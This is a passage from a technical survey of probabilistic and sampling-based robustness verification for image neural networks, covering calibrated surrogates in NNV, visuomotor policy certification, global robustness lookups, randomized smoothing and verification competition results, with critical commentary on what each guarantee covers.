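| Lung Segmentation | 512 × 512, grey | 14.8 million | 262,144 | 5.6 minutes |
| OCTA-500 | 304 × 304, grey | 5.5 million | 92,416 | 9.8 minutes |
| CamVid | 720 × 960, colour | 12.5 million | 8,294,400 | 18.3 minutes |
| Cityscapes | 1024 × 2048, colour | 65.9 million | 2,490,368 | 3.5 minutes |

The experiments on the first three datasets either perturbed the whole image within an L2 or L∞ limit or darkened a random selection of bright pixels. The selections ranged from about 1% to 6% of the image. For CamVid, 6% is 41,472 pixels with three colour channels each, or 124,416 coefficients.

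The darkening tests cover a narrower range than their description suggests. Each selected value starts above 150 on the 255-point brightness scale and can fall to zero, yet the stated magnitude is 5/255. This appears to be the width of the range. If so, the attack blacks out the selected pixels almost completely, and the guarantee covers only the few brightness levels nearest zero.

α,β-CROWN and NNV's deterministic mode both ran out of memory on the same three networks, on a machine with 48 gigabytes of graphics memory and 512 gigabytes of main memory. Of the methods tested, only the probabilistic one produced results at these network sizes. However, the perturbations were also large, and smaller ones might have been easier for the deterministic tools.

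To see how loose the bounds were, the team drew a million perturbations of one CamVid image with 6% of its pixels darkened. In total, the observed score ranges were 53% as wide as the calculated ranges. About three outputs in a million fell outside the calculated ranges, far fewer than the permitted one in a thousand, partly because an output can exceed the error bound and still land inside the enlarged set.

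Hashemi and colleagues plot the average share of robust pixels for these three datasets, over 200 images each. For Cityscapes, they also tabulate the share of pixels left uncertified by the naive method and by SegCertify and AdaptiveCertify, which use randomized smoothing. Smoothing adds strong random noise to many copies of the image and takes the most common label at each pixel. At an L2 radius of 0.17, SegCertify left 7% of pixels uncertified, AdaptiveCertify 5% and the naive method 0.064%. At a radius of 0.82, these shares rose to 39%, 28% and 0.076%.

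This comparison is weak evidence about which method is better, because the guarantees cover different things. Smoothing's guarantee covers every change within the radius, including an attacker's, but only for the smoothed network, while the naive method's guarantee covers the original network under random changes. The radii are also tiny for random changes, as in PROVERO's ImageNet tests. Even at 0.82, a typical value changes by less than a tenth of one brightness level if pixels run from 0 to 1, so almost every label should stay the same. The surrogate gave about the same results as the naive method in this test, so the test is not evidence for the surrogate.

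### What random coefficients reach

The ReLU surrogate's reachable set covers every combination of coefficients, but its error bound, like DeepPAC's, comes from random draws, which may miss the extremes. This is more likely when d, the number of coefficients, is large. With three uniform coefficients, the chance that all three fall in the 5% of their ranges nearest a given corner is 1 in 8,000, so about one of 8,000 calibration draws would land there. With 30 coefficients, the chance is about 10^-39, so almost certainly none would, and the surrogate's error near the corner is unknown.

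The clipping block makes this worse because its hull consists of combinations of outputs from random draws, so neither the hull nor the error box uses any evidence about the corners. The block's ability to handle 124,416 coefficients therefore helps only when the disturbances are random, not when an attacker can choose the coefficients.

Keeping d small limits the guarantee to images that the chosen patterns can produce. A CamVid image has 2,073,600 input values, and a family with three coefficients covers only a three-dimensional slice of that space.

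The real disturbances must also follow the distribution used for calibration. If real haze is usually thick but the calibration drew every density equally often, the excluded 0.1% of draws could make up a much larger share of real images. Hashemi and colleagues suggest a robust form of conformal inference to allow for such shifts, but leave it to future work.

Certifying every frame of a video this way isn't practical, because each new image needs its own calibration sample. At 18.3 minutes each, 200 CamVid images take about 61 hours.

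### NNV3's probabilistic mode

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) adds the method to the September 2026 version of NNV, an open-source verification tool for MATLAB. NNV stores sets of values as "star sets", in which each point is a centre plus a weighted sum of directions, with linear constraints on the weights. The enlarged surrogate set is also a star set, so NNV can check it with the same routines it uses for deterministic results. If any step of an analysis uses the probabilistic mode, the final answer carries that step's η and δ.

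The tool first searches for a counterexample with random inputs, then fits and calibrates the surrogate. It reports that a property holds if the resulting set contains none of the outputs the user has declared unsafe. Tumlin and colleagues state that the set may leave out the outputs of some inputs, so this result is not a proof.

They tested the mode on TinyYOLO, an object detector from the 2023 verification competition, with a perturbation limit of 1/255. The tool verified all three properties they picked at random from the benchmark's 72, taking 111 to 132 seconds for each. Each run used 9,230 calibration samples, which gives η = 0.1% and δ = 0.001 when the second-largest error is the bound. Using the largest error instead would need 6,905 samples for the same guarantee. These results show that the mode can run on a network of this kind, but three properties are too few to estimate how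 often it succeeds. The team calls the test a feasibility demonstration and notes that memory use grows with the number of outputs and that each output condition requires its own linear program.

### Robots that act from camera images

Visuomotor policies, which are robot controllers that turn camera images directly into movements, have large image networks but small outputs. In *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (August 2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues studied how far the commands from such a policy change when the robot's fixed camera shifts slightly. Six numbers describe the shift, three for rotations of up to one degree either way and three for movements of up to one millimetre.

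They left a ResNet18 image network unchanged and compressed its features to 32 numbers. A small policy network turns these numbers, the robot's position and the task into ten steps of seven commands each. During training, they passed a box around the 32 numbers through the policy and penalised the width of the resulting set of commands. Passing a box through the whole system would be impractical, because the bounds become too loose in the image network.

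The guarantee comes from sampling. For each of 200 simulated starting situations, they drew one camera shift and recorded the largest change in any movement command over 16 moments of the task. The second-largest of these 200 values is the radius, and the change in a new case should stay within it with 99% probability. They measured the full system's commands directly, so there is no surrogate error to add.

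| Training method | Radius, three training runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.231, 0.181, 0.191 | 0.191 |
| Matching commands across camera views | 0.220, 0.201, 0.186 | 0.201 |
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 0.173, 0.138, 0.114 | 0.138 |
| Penalising the set's width | 0.111, 0.113, 0.077 | 0.111 |

The radius is in the units of the robot's commands. On 100 further starting situations, between 99% and 100% of the changes stayed within it. One of the adversarially trained policies fell short of the required 85% success rate at the task, while all three policies trained with the width penalty met it.

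These results concern one task, putting a bowl in a drawer. In a separate comparison over ten tasks, the width penalty reduced the radius by a median factor of about two relative to training with altered images alone. On the bowl task, though, its radius was slightly larger, at 0.293 against 0.250. Training with the penalty also met the success requirement on only three tasks, so a small radius is of little use on the other seven.

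The 99% probability is an average over possible calibration samples, with no separate δ for the chance of drawing a sample that gives too low a bound. When the bound is the second-largest of 200 values, there is about a 40% chance that more than 1% of new cases exceed it. Using about 920 starting situations instead of 200 would reduce that chance to 0.1%. The 99% is also taken over both starting situations and camera shifts, so it may not hold for a particular scene.

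## Extending checks on sampled inputs to a whole data distribution

Most of the methods so far certify one image at a time, so each new image needs a new analysis. DeepSafe's regions apply only to inputs that fall inside them, and gRoMA's averages don't show which images are fragile. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) instead checks a large random sample of images once, then uses the results to give each new image a robustness radius based only on the network's confidence in its prediction.

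### Robustness for confident predictions

Since no network that uses more than one label can be locally robust at every input, definitions of global robustness exempt some inputs. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) adds an "abstain" label and requires any two inputs within distance r of each other to get the same label unless at least one is labeled "abstain". A network that always abstained would meet this definition, so the definition is useful only for networks that are also accurate.

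Blohm and colleagues do not require local robustness at inputs on which the network has low confidence. They measure confidence as the largest softmax output, which they calculate by raising e to the power of each class score and dividing the largest result by the sum of all the results. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of about 0.67. The network is globally robust for a radius r and a confidence threshold κ if it is locally robust at radius r wherever its confidence is at least κ.

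Proving robustness for every input is much harder than proving local robustness, because neither the input nor its altered copy is fixed. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) report that the previous best method handled 15 ReLU units, while theirs handled up to 500. They also found that the property can fail even for networks that seem secure, because any change of label counts as a failure, even if the network barely favours the new label. Their weaker version requires two nearby inputs to share a label only if the network is confident about both. Blohm and colleagues keep the stricter property but allow it to fail for a small share of the inputs the network is confident about.

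### Reducing each image to two numbers

For each sampled image, the method records only the network's confidence and the robustness radius returned by a local check, such as a verifier or an attack. For a given r and κ, a counterexample is an image with a radius below r and a confidence of at least κ. If we plot confidence on the horizontal axis and radius on the vertical axis, the counterexamples lie in a region at the lower right, and each choice of r and κ gives a different region.

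The plain sampling bound limits the probability of a single region whose r and κ the user fixed in advance. But the user wants to pick the largest r without a counterexample, for every possible κ, after seeing the sample. The plain bound doesn't apply then, because the choice of region depends on the sample.

An ε-net is a finite set of points that includes at least one point from every region whose probability is η or more. (The name comes from ε, the usual symbol for this threshold.) If the sample is an ε-net, every region without a sampled point has a probability below η, even if the user chose the region after seeing the sample.

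### VC dimension and the sample size

The number of draws needed to form an ε-net depends on how flexible the regions are. The standard measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of points from which the regions can pick out every possible subset.

Take an image A with radius 0.01 and confidence 0.7, and an image B with radius 0.03 and confidence 0.9.

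| r | κ | Images in the region |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.6 | neither |
| 0.02 | 0.6 | A |
| 0.04 | 0.8 | B |
| 0.04 | 0.6 | A and B |

The regions can pick out all four subsets of some pair of points, so their VC dimension is at least 2. Among any three points, take one with the largest radius and one with the lowest confidence. A region that contains both has an r above all three radii and a κ no higher than any of the three confidences, so it contains all three points. No region can therefore contain only those two points, or only one point if it has both the largest radius and the lowest confidence. The VC dimension is exactly 2.

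Blohm and colleagues prove that n independent draws form an ε-net with probability at least 1 − δ if

n ≥ (2/(η ln 2)) × (ln(1/δ) + d ln(2n) − ln(1 − e^(−nη/8))),

where d is the VC dimension. Because n appears on both sides, they find the smallest valid value numerically. The number of pixels, classes or layers doesn't affect n, since every image becomes a point on the same two-dimensional plot.

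According to *Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems* (Blohm, 2025), an earlier version of the method used balls in the input space as its regions. The VC dimension of L2 balls is one more than the number of input values, so it is 785 for MNIST images. With η = 0.0001 and δ = 0.005, the formula would then require about 470 million draws, compared with 989,534 when each image is represented by two numbers. A single region fixed in advance would need about 53,000 clean draws, so covering every choice of r and κ takes about 19 times as many.

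### The minimum share of confident inputs

The ε-net limits the probability that an input is both confident and fragile. This limit isn't very informative if confident inputs are rare. For example, if the limit η is 0.0001 and only one image in 20,000 reaches the confidence threshold κ, all of those images could be fragile and the probability would still be below the limit.

Blohm and colleagues therefore set a minimum share c of inputs that must reach the threshold. From the sampled confidences, they calculate a maximum threshold κ_max that at least a share c of all inputs should reach. They allow an error chance of δ/2 for this step and δ/2 for the ε-net. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following then holds for every r and every κ up to κ_max for which the sample contains no counterexample:

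Pr(radius at x < r, given that the confidence at x ≥ κ) < η/c.

This property is called probably approximately global robustness. The stricter setting, with η = 0.0001 and c = 0.01, allows up to 1% of sufficiently confident inputs to have a smaller radius. The looser setting, with η = 0.0025 and c = 0.05, allows up to 5%. Lower confidence thresholds can have tighter limits because more inputs reach them. Blohm's thesis gives a version that divides η by the observed share of confident inputs minus a small allowance. If half of the 989,534 sampled images reach the threshold, the limit in the stricter setting is about 0.02%.

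### Looking up a radius

To get a radius for a new image, the method takes the smallest radius among the stored images with at least the same confidence. The five stored images below are far too few for a real guarantee, but they show how the lookup works.

| Stored image | Confidence | Radius from the local check |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.06 |
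| E | 0.97 | 0.05 |

A new image with a confidence of 0.75 gets a radius of 0.02, the smallest among C, D and E. At a confidence of 0.85, only D and E qualify, and the radius is 0.05. At 0.99, no stored image qualifies, so the method returns no radius. The lookup has three steps: a radius of 0.01 for confidences up to 0.55, 0.02 up to 0.80 and 0.05 up to 0.97. B and D do not affect the lookup.

The real lookup stops at κ_max. About 1.3% of the sampled images lie above κ_max in the stricter setting, and about 6.8% in the looser one. New images above κ_max get no radius of their own, but they still belong to the group covered by the guarantee for κ_max.

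The method uses instance-based reasoning, but the stored images need not resemble the new one. For example, an image of a truck could get its radius from an image of a cat. Blohm notes that the method ignores how close the sampled images are to one another, and that using these distances might reduce the number of local checks.

The guarantee covers all images with a confidence of at least κ as a group, and images at exactly κ may be more fragile than the rest. Suppose at most 1% of the images with a confidence of 0.60 or more are fragile, and 2% of that group have confidences between 0.60 and 0.61. All the fragile images could fall in this band, so up to half the images there could be fragile.

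Blohm and colleagues also bound the chance that a random new image has a smaller radius than the lookup gives for that image's confidence. This chance is below η times the number of steps. With η = 0.0001 and 60 steps, the most steps in any of their experiments, the bound is 0.6%.

### Results on 40 networks

Blohm and colleagues trained ten networks of each of four types, half with standard training and half with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. For the local check, some runs used auto_LiRPA, an incomplete verifier, with a binary search for the largest L∞ radius it could prove. These runs used the looser setting, with 31,635 images. Others used a PGD attack that ran until the label changed, under the stricter setting, with 989,534 images. In the last two columns, the first figure is for standard training and the second for adversarial training.

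| Network | Weights | Local check | Minutes per run | Runs that agreed with the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 39,000 | auto_LiRPA | 8.3 / 8.3 | 25 of 25 / 25 of 25 |
| ConvBig, MNIST | 1.7 million | auto_LiRPA | 245 / 246 | 15 of 15 / 13 of 15 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 39,000 | PGD | 0.2 / 0.3 | 25 of 25 / 19 of 25 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 272,000 | PGD | 4.5 / 133.4 | 17 of 25 / 25 of 25 |
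| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 9.5 million | PGD | 38.8 / 308 | 25 of 25 / 22 of 25 |

To test each lookup, they measured the radii of 10,000 test images not used in training or sampling. They checked whether the share of fragile images stayed within the limit at every threshold, and whether the number of images below the lookup was as low as the bound implies. Both were true in 211 of the 230 runs.

Blohm and colleagues suggest that unrepresentative validation data may explain most of the 19 exceptions. Five of the fully connected network's six exceptions came from one split of the data, and they saw a similar pattern for ResNet20. They count 5 exceptions in 180 runs (2.8%) after leaving out all the runs in those two groups, and they consider this close to the δ of 1%. But they chose which groups to leave out after seeing the results, and the rate across all runs is 8.3%.

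Some exceptions could also be due to chance. Near κ_max in the stricter setting, only about 130 of the 10,000 test images may qualify, so two fragile ones would exceed the 1% limit. The runs are also not independent, because many repeated the procedure on the same network. The results are fairly good evidence that the lookup carries over to similar images, but they don't confirm the exact error rates.

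### Cost and accuracy of the local check

The number of images needed is the same for any network, but the time to check each one varies. With auto_LiRPA, each image took about 0.47 seconds on ConvBig and about 0.016 seconds on the smaller fully connected network. ConvBig has about 43 times as many weights and took about 30 times as long.

A run on VGG11 also took about eight times as long after adversarial training as after standard training, probably because the attack needed more steps to change the label. At ten seconds per image, an exact verifier would need about 115 days to check 989,534 images on one machine. Blohm and colleagues left the exact verifier Marabou out of their repeated experiments because of its computational demands.

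The type of check also determines what the guarantee covers. A verifier such as auto_LiRPA gives a lower bound on the true radius, so any error makes the lookup more cautious. An attack gives only an upper bound, so the lookup can return a radius that is too large. In the five-image example, if C's true radius were 0.012 but the attack found 0.02, the lookup would assign a radius of 0.02 instead of 0.012 to a new image with a confidence of 0.75.

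When PGD is the check, the guarantee applies only to PGD attacks with the same settings. The tests on new images can't reveal this limitation, because they use the same attack to measure the radii. All the CIFAR-10 results depend on PGD, so ConvBig on MNIST is the only convolutional network in the main experiments with a guarantee about its true radii.

*PROSAC* (2025) also gives statistical guarantees based on attacks, but it defines safety with respect to a specified attack. This makes the scope of the guarantee clear, though a model that is safe under one attack may still fail under another.

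### Noisy copies and distribution shift

The theorem requires independent draws from the data distribution. Blohm and colleagues approximated these by picking validation images at random and adding noise with a standard deviation of 8/256 to every pixel. For CIFAR-10, the 989,534 draws came from only 10,000 photographs, with about 99 noisy copies of each. A kind of image that makes up 0.01% of real data has about a 37% chance of being absent from a pool of 10,000, and adding noise to the other images doesn't supply it. Therefore, η = 0.0001 holds for noisy copies of these photographs but not necessarily for new photographs.

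Blohm and colleagues give a correction for such differences. Let Λ be the total variation distance between the real distribution and the sampled one, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. The limit η/c then becomes

(η + Λ)/(c − Λ).

For example, suppose one real image in a thousand shows fog, the sample contains no fog, and the two distributions are otherwise the same. Then Λ is 0.001. The network could be confident but fragile on all the foggy images, which would add 0.001 to the probability of a counterexample. In general, a shift of this size can also lower the share of confident images by 0.001. Allowing for both changes raises the limit in the stricter setting from 1% to 0.0011/0.009, or about 12%.

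| Λ | Limit with η = 0.0001, c = 0.01 | Limit with η = 0.0025, c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5% |
| 0.001 | 12% | 7% |
| 0.003 | 44% | 12% |
| 0.005 | none | 17% |

The stricter setting is more sensitive to shift because its c is smaller. At Λ = 0.005, its formula gives more than 100%, so it sets no limit.

The experiments don't measure Λ. It is probably close to 1 between the two distributions of images, because every noisy copy lies very near a validation photograph and most new photographs don't. But the proof uses only the distributions of confidence and radius, which may differ much less. Measuring that difference precisely enough would take a lot of data. Even for confidence alone, 10,000 real images leave an uncertainty of about 1.6 percentage points at 99% confidence, more than three times the shift that makes the stricter guarantee useless.

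### Images that an attacker has already altered

The lookup's guarantee covers only new images drawn from the data distribution, so it does not apply to an image that an attacker has already altered. If the network gives an adversarial example a confidence of 0.95, the five-image lookup returns a radius of 0.05, even though the correctly classified original may be much closer than that.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) addresses this case with a test that takes little compute, such as a confidence threshold, to approve or reject each image the system receives. The threshold is set using unlabelled clean images so that, at most 5% of the time, the system approves an image whose predicted label an attacker has changed. The guarantee holds for every change to the image within the chosen radius, and only the original image has to come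 from the data distribution. As with the conformal rank argument, the guarantee holds on average over calibration samples and has no separate δ.

In an ImageNet experiment with randomized smoothing at an L2 radius of 0.14, the full smoothing certificate accepted 70% of images and needed 2,000 forward passes for each. The faster test accepted 56% with 51 passes, 50 of which were for choosing the label. Running the full certificate only on images that the faster test rejected raised the accepted share to 72%, with an average of 829 passes.

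## How cost and guarantees change with image size and network size

The number of samples required by the plain sampling bound does not depend on image size or network depth, which is the main advantage of sampling. Sampling methods can still become slow or uninformative as images grow, for reasons that differ between methods.

*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) bounds a failure probability without sampling. An incomplete verifier such as CROWN bounds the margin above and below by linear functions of the pixel values that hold throughout the neighbourhood. The label holds wherever the lower function is positive. For a stated noise distribution, a formula gives the probability that this function is positive, and therefore an upper limit on p with no error chance δ. With p limited to 0.01%, the certified radius was larger than in a worst-case analysis by up to 78.9% on small networks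 and up to 32.8% on large ones.

The gain in radius is limited because the linear functions must enclose the margin over the whole neighbourhood, and they become looser as it grows. If 784 pixels have equal weights and uniform noise, the sum of their changes stays below about 60r in 99.99% of draws, while the worst case is 784r. Without the loosening, this difference would allow a radius 13 times as large.

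| Method | What it samples | What a positive result establishes | Access needed | Largest test | What drives the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSafe | nothing | no failure in a ball around a cluster's centre | weights | MNIST, 784 inputs | solver time per query |
| Deep k-nearest neighbours | calibration images | nothing about nearby images | layer outputs | small convolutional networks, 32×32 colour images | neighbour search at every layer |
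| DeepGame | sequences of changes | bounds on the robustness radius | scores and a Lipschitz constant | four convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | grid points |
| Multilevel splitting | perturbed copies | an estimate of p | scores | CIFAR-100 network, 2 million weights | levels and steps per level |
| PROVERO | perturbed copies | p ≤ η plus a tolerance | labels | VGG16, ImageNet | draws, roughly 1/η |
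| RoMA | perturbed copies | an estimate of p, if the scores are normal | confidences | VGG16, CIFAR-10 | copies per image |
| DeepPAC | perturbed copies | p ≤ η | scores | ResNet50, ImageNet | weights in the surrogate |
| ε-ProVe, RF-ProVe | points in each box | at most a share η of each box fails | labels | 30 inputs, no images | number of boxes |
| Probabilistic hulls, branch and bound | at most, points that guide the cuts | an interval certain to contain p | weights | nine inputs, no images | number of boxes |
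| NNV's calibrated surrogate | perturbed copies | outputs stay in a computed set with probability 1 − η | scores | segmentation of 720×960 colour images | fitting the surrogate |
| Global robustness lookup | images from the data | few confident images have a smaller radius | scores and a local check | VGG11, CIFAR-10 | time per local check |
| PROVEN | nothing | p ≤ η | weights | MNIST and CIFAR networks | looseness of the linear functions |
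| Randomized smoothing | noisy copies | a majority vote stays the same within a radius | labels | ImageNet classifiers | votes per image |
| α,β-CROWN | nothing | no failure in the neighbourhood | weights | VGG16, ImageNet | ReLU units that may be active or inactive |

PROVERO, DeepPAC, the two sampled box methods, NNV's surrogate, the lookup and smoothing each have an error probability δ, but splitting and RoMA don't provide one.

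### Draws, computation and the wrong distribution

The allowed failure probability η sets the number of draws. The plain sampling bound requires a run of draws without a failure, which at δ = 0.001 and 1,000 images a second takes about seven seconds for η = 0.1%, two hours for one in a million and 80 days for one in a billion.

The time per draw grows with image size and network size. A convolutional layer does the same work at every position, so doubling an image's height and width requires about four times the computation, which raises the two hours to about eight. Doubling the number of filters in every layer also requires about four times the computation, because there are twice as many filters and each reads twice as many channels.

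The computation needed for an exact analysis can grow far faster. In *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020) verified two ImageNet networks, VGG16 and VGG19, for small sets of images derived from attacks. They represent each set as a central image plus weighted patterns of change. At a pooling layer, any of the four numbers in a 2-by-2 block may be the largest, depending on those patterns' weights, and the exact method creates a set for each possibility. VGG16's first pooling layer outputs 112 × 112 × 64 numbers, so the worst case is 4^802,816 sets.

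Even the preparation can be slow. Tran and colleagues calculate that finding the exact range of every number in a 224 × 224 × 32 layer would take about ten hours, at a hundredth of a second per linear program. So they estimate the ranges quickly and solve linear programs only where the estimates are inconclusive.

Extra draws don't help if the sample comes from the wrong distribution. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested a network on ImageNet pictures with strong Gaussian noise. It classified 57% correctly when they added the noise in memory, but only 10% when they used the published noisy pictures, which were saved as compressed JPEGs, although a person can hardly see the difference. On one picture, the network's answer changed from "space shuttle" with 99% confidence to "submarine" with 52%. A million draws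 in memory would have estimated the failure rate at 43%, accurate to about a tenth of a percentage point, while the rate on the saved files was 90%.

The number of input values matters most to methods that must cover the neighbourhood. DeepPAC's surrogate has a weight for every pixel value unless the method groups pixels, and the number of grid points or boxes multiplies with every input that a method divides. Plain sampling avoids this growth, but in a large image nearly all the draws land at about the same distance from x, and the nearest failure may be much closer.

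### How close a rare failure can be

Suppose every pixel value receives independent normal noise with standard deviation σ, and the network's decision boundary is flat and lies at distance d from x. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is normal with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has, and the network fails when it exceeds d. Therefore

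p = Φ(−d/σ), or d = −σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ used in RoMA. The whole noise vector is much longer, typically σ√n for n pixel values, which is 388σ for a 224 × 224 colour image.

| Failure probability p | Distance to a flat boundary | Typical noise length divided by this distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 3.09σ | 126 |
| 10^-6 | 4.75σ | 82 |
| 10^-9 | 6.00σ | 65 |
| 10^-12 | 7.03σ | 55 |

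If about one draw in a million fails, the failure boundary is 82 times closer to the image than the draws are. If failures were a million times rarer still, the boundary would move only from 4.75σ to 7.03σ.

This formula doesn't hold for every network. For example, a network could label every input within 391σ of x correctly and every input beyond that incorrectly. Its failure probability would also be about 10^-6, but the nearest failure would be 391σ away.

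Ford and colleagues' result holds for all networks, but it applies to the noisy copies rather than to x itself. If p is below one half, at least half of the noisy copies have a failure within a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(p). They derive this from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which implies that, among all failure regions with the same probability, one with a flat boundary is on average the farthest from the noisy copies. In the example of the distant shell, a typical copy is 388σ from x but only about 3σ from the shell, which is within the 4.75σ limit.

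For the original image, the evidence is experimental. Ford and colleagues found the noise level σ at which 1% of an image's noisy copies failed, then used the PGD attack to look for the nearest failure. On several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the distance PGD found was close to the distance expected for a flat boundary for most images. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The flat-boundary formula puts the nearest image with that label at a distance of 0.247. PGD found one at 0.189, and an attack that allowed any wrong label found a failure at 0.024.

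An adversarially trained MNIST network was an exception. It resisted small attacks better than an ordinary network but handled noise no better, so a noise test would not have shown the improvement.

These results matter less when nobody chooses the perturbation. Weng and colleagues mention data rounding, preprocessing and background noise as sources of random error. Wang and colleagues describe a German standard, DIN SPEC 92001-2, that distinguishes resistance to deliberate attacks from resistance to data corruption. If a camera's noise is Gaussian and independent from frame to frame, a failure probability of 10^-6 at 30 frames a second means about one wrong label every nine hours. An engineer can decide whether the system tolerates that rate without knowing how close the failures are to the input.

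The distinction is less clear when an attacker can submit many images. Weng and colleagues cite earlier work in which random Gaussian noise fooled Google's image-recognition service. If each noisy copy has probability p = 10^-6 of fooling the network, an attacker who submits a million copies should expect about one success, without knowing anything about the network.

### Randomized smoothing certifies a majority vote

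Randomized smoothing, which SegCertify applies to each pixel, gives a guarantee against attackers, but only for the smoothed classifier, which returns the most common label that the original network gives to noisy copies of an image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the winning label's true share of the votes is at least p_A, and p_A is above one half, the label stays the same for every change with an L2 size below

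R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The proof relies on the worst possible network, the one whose vote share falls fastest as an attacker shifts the image. That network has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. After a shift of size d, its vote share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), which is above one half as long as d is less than R. Every other network with the same p_A has at least this vote share after the same shift, so the result needs no assumption about the network. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone can't justify a larger radius.

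If the failure probability is 10^-6, p_A is 0.999999 and R is 4.75σ, the same distance as before. The smoothed classifier's label can't change within that distance of x, but half of the noisy copies of x are within that distance of an input that the original network gets wrong.

In practice, p_A has to come from a sample. After n unanimous votes, the lower bound on the winning share is δ^(1/n), which is the plain sampling bound again. With δ = 0.001:

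| Unanimous votes | Largest vote share p_A they establish | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |
| 10 million | 0.9999993 | 4.83σ |
| 1 billion | 0.999999993 | 5.68σ |

At the upper end, taking a hundred times as many votes adds only about one σ or less. Cohen and colleagues decided against multilevel splitting, which can estimate much smaller failure probabilities, because it appeared to lack a formal high-probability guarantee.

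A larger σ also increases the radius, but the network has to recognise noisier images. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed ImageNet classifier was correct on 67% of unaltered images and certifiably correct on 49% at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, the figures were 44% on unaltered images and 12% at a radius of 3.

Image size makes these radii harder to compare with the L∞ limits in other tests. An L2 radius of 1 covers every L∞ change of up to 1/√n, where n is the number of pixel values across all colour channels. On the usual 0–255 brightness scale, this is 4.6 levels for a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.66 of a level for a 224 × 224 colour image.

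Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise. A 224 × 224 image has 16 pixels for each pixel in a 56 × 56 image, and averaging 16 pixels reduces independent noise by a factor of four. A network that can use this redundancy could work with four times the σ. The certified L2 radius would be four times as large, which offsets the fourfold increase in √n.

Using the same σ for every image is a compromise between accuracy at small and large radii. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed network to choose σ for each image. The certificate is valid only where this choice stays the same, so the final radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii, and their error probabilities add up. On CIFAR-10, at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1, certified accuracy was 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% higher in relative terms than with earlier adaptive methods.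 The method needs about 60% more computation than standard smoothing. On ImageNet, the reported gains were 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much larger gains. The method treats the network as linear near the image and calculates how the noise passes through it. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy at an L1 radius of 3 was 81.0% with uniform noise, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method tested, and certification was nearly ten times faster. But the calculation depends on the linear approximation, while Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any network, so some of the gain may come from the stronger assumption.

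### Which convolutional networks verifiers can settle

When Baluta and colleagues tested PROVERO in 2020, the incomplete verifier ERAN timed out on VGG16. In VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties for a VGG16 network. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on the main image networks in the competition, as Ladner and colleagues report them. A property counts as settled if the tool proved it or found a valid counterexample.

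| Networks | Weights | Input values | Proved | Counterexamples | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| Malware classifiers | 0.1–1.5 million | about 4,000 | 121 | 29 | 100% |
| Indoor scenes with camera movement | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 99% |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | not clearly reported | 8,112 | 66 | 0 | 92% |
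| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 89% |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Binarised traffic-sign networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| Networks trained for certification, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet | not reported | 3,072 or more | 27 | 11 | 63% |

The number of weights doesn't reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has nearly 40 times as many weights as the TinyImageNet network, yet α,β-CROWN settled every VGG16 property. These properties ranged from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 values, and changing one pixel leaves far fewer ReLU units undecided. The time limit also averaged 20 minutes per property, compared with 100 seconds for the ResNets. The 18 proofs therefore don't show that a verifier can handle every L∞ neighbourhood on VGG16.

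The choice of test images also affects the shares. For the ResNets, the α,β-CROWN team removed images that basic CROWN could already prove, so the remaining ones are harder than average. In the last row, α,β-CROWN had earlier timed out on 18 of the 60 problems (30%), compared with 5% of the 60,000 tasks they were drawn from.

Training also matters. The last row's networks were built for certification, which lowered their accuracy, and they classified only 41% to 42% of TinyImageNet images correctly. Binarised networks, whose weights or internal values are limited to 1 and −1, were harder to verify. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks.

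An incomplete method is sometimes enough on its own. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for a counterexample with PGD and then runs CROWN and an optimised version of CROWN, without splitting. It proved 120 of the 121 robust malware cases. It proved none of the CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet cases, partly because the team had removed the easy ones.

NNV's developers tested its probabilistic mode on the same YOLO benchmark. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 properties, so most now have a deterministic proof. The case for a probabilistic result is stronger on the large segmentation networks, where deterministic tools ran out of memory.

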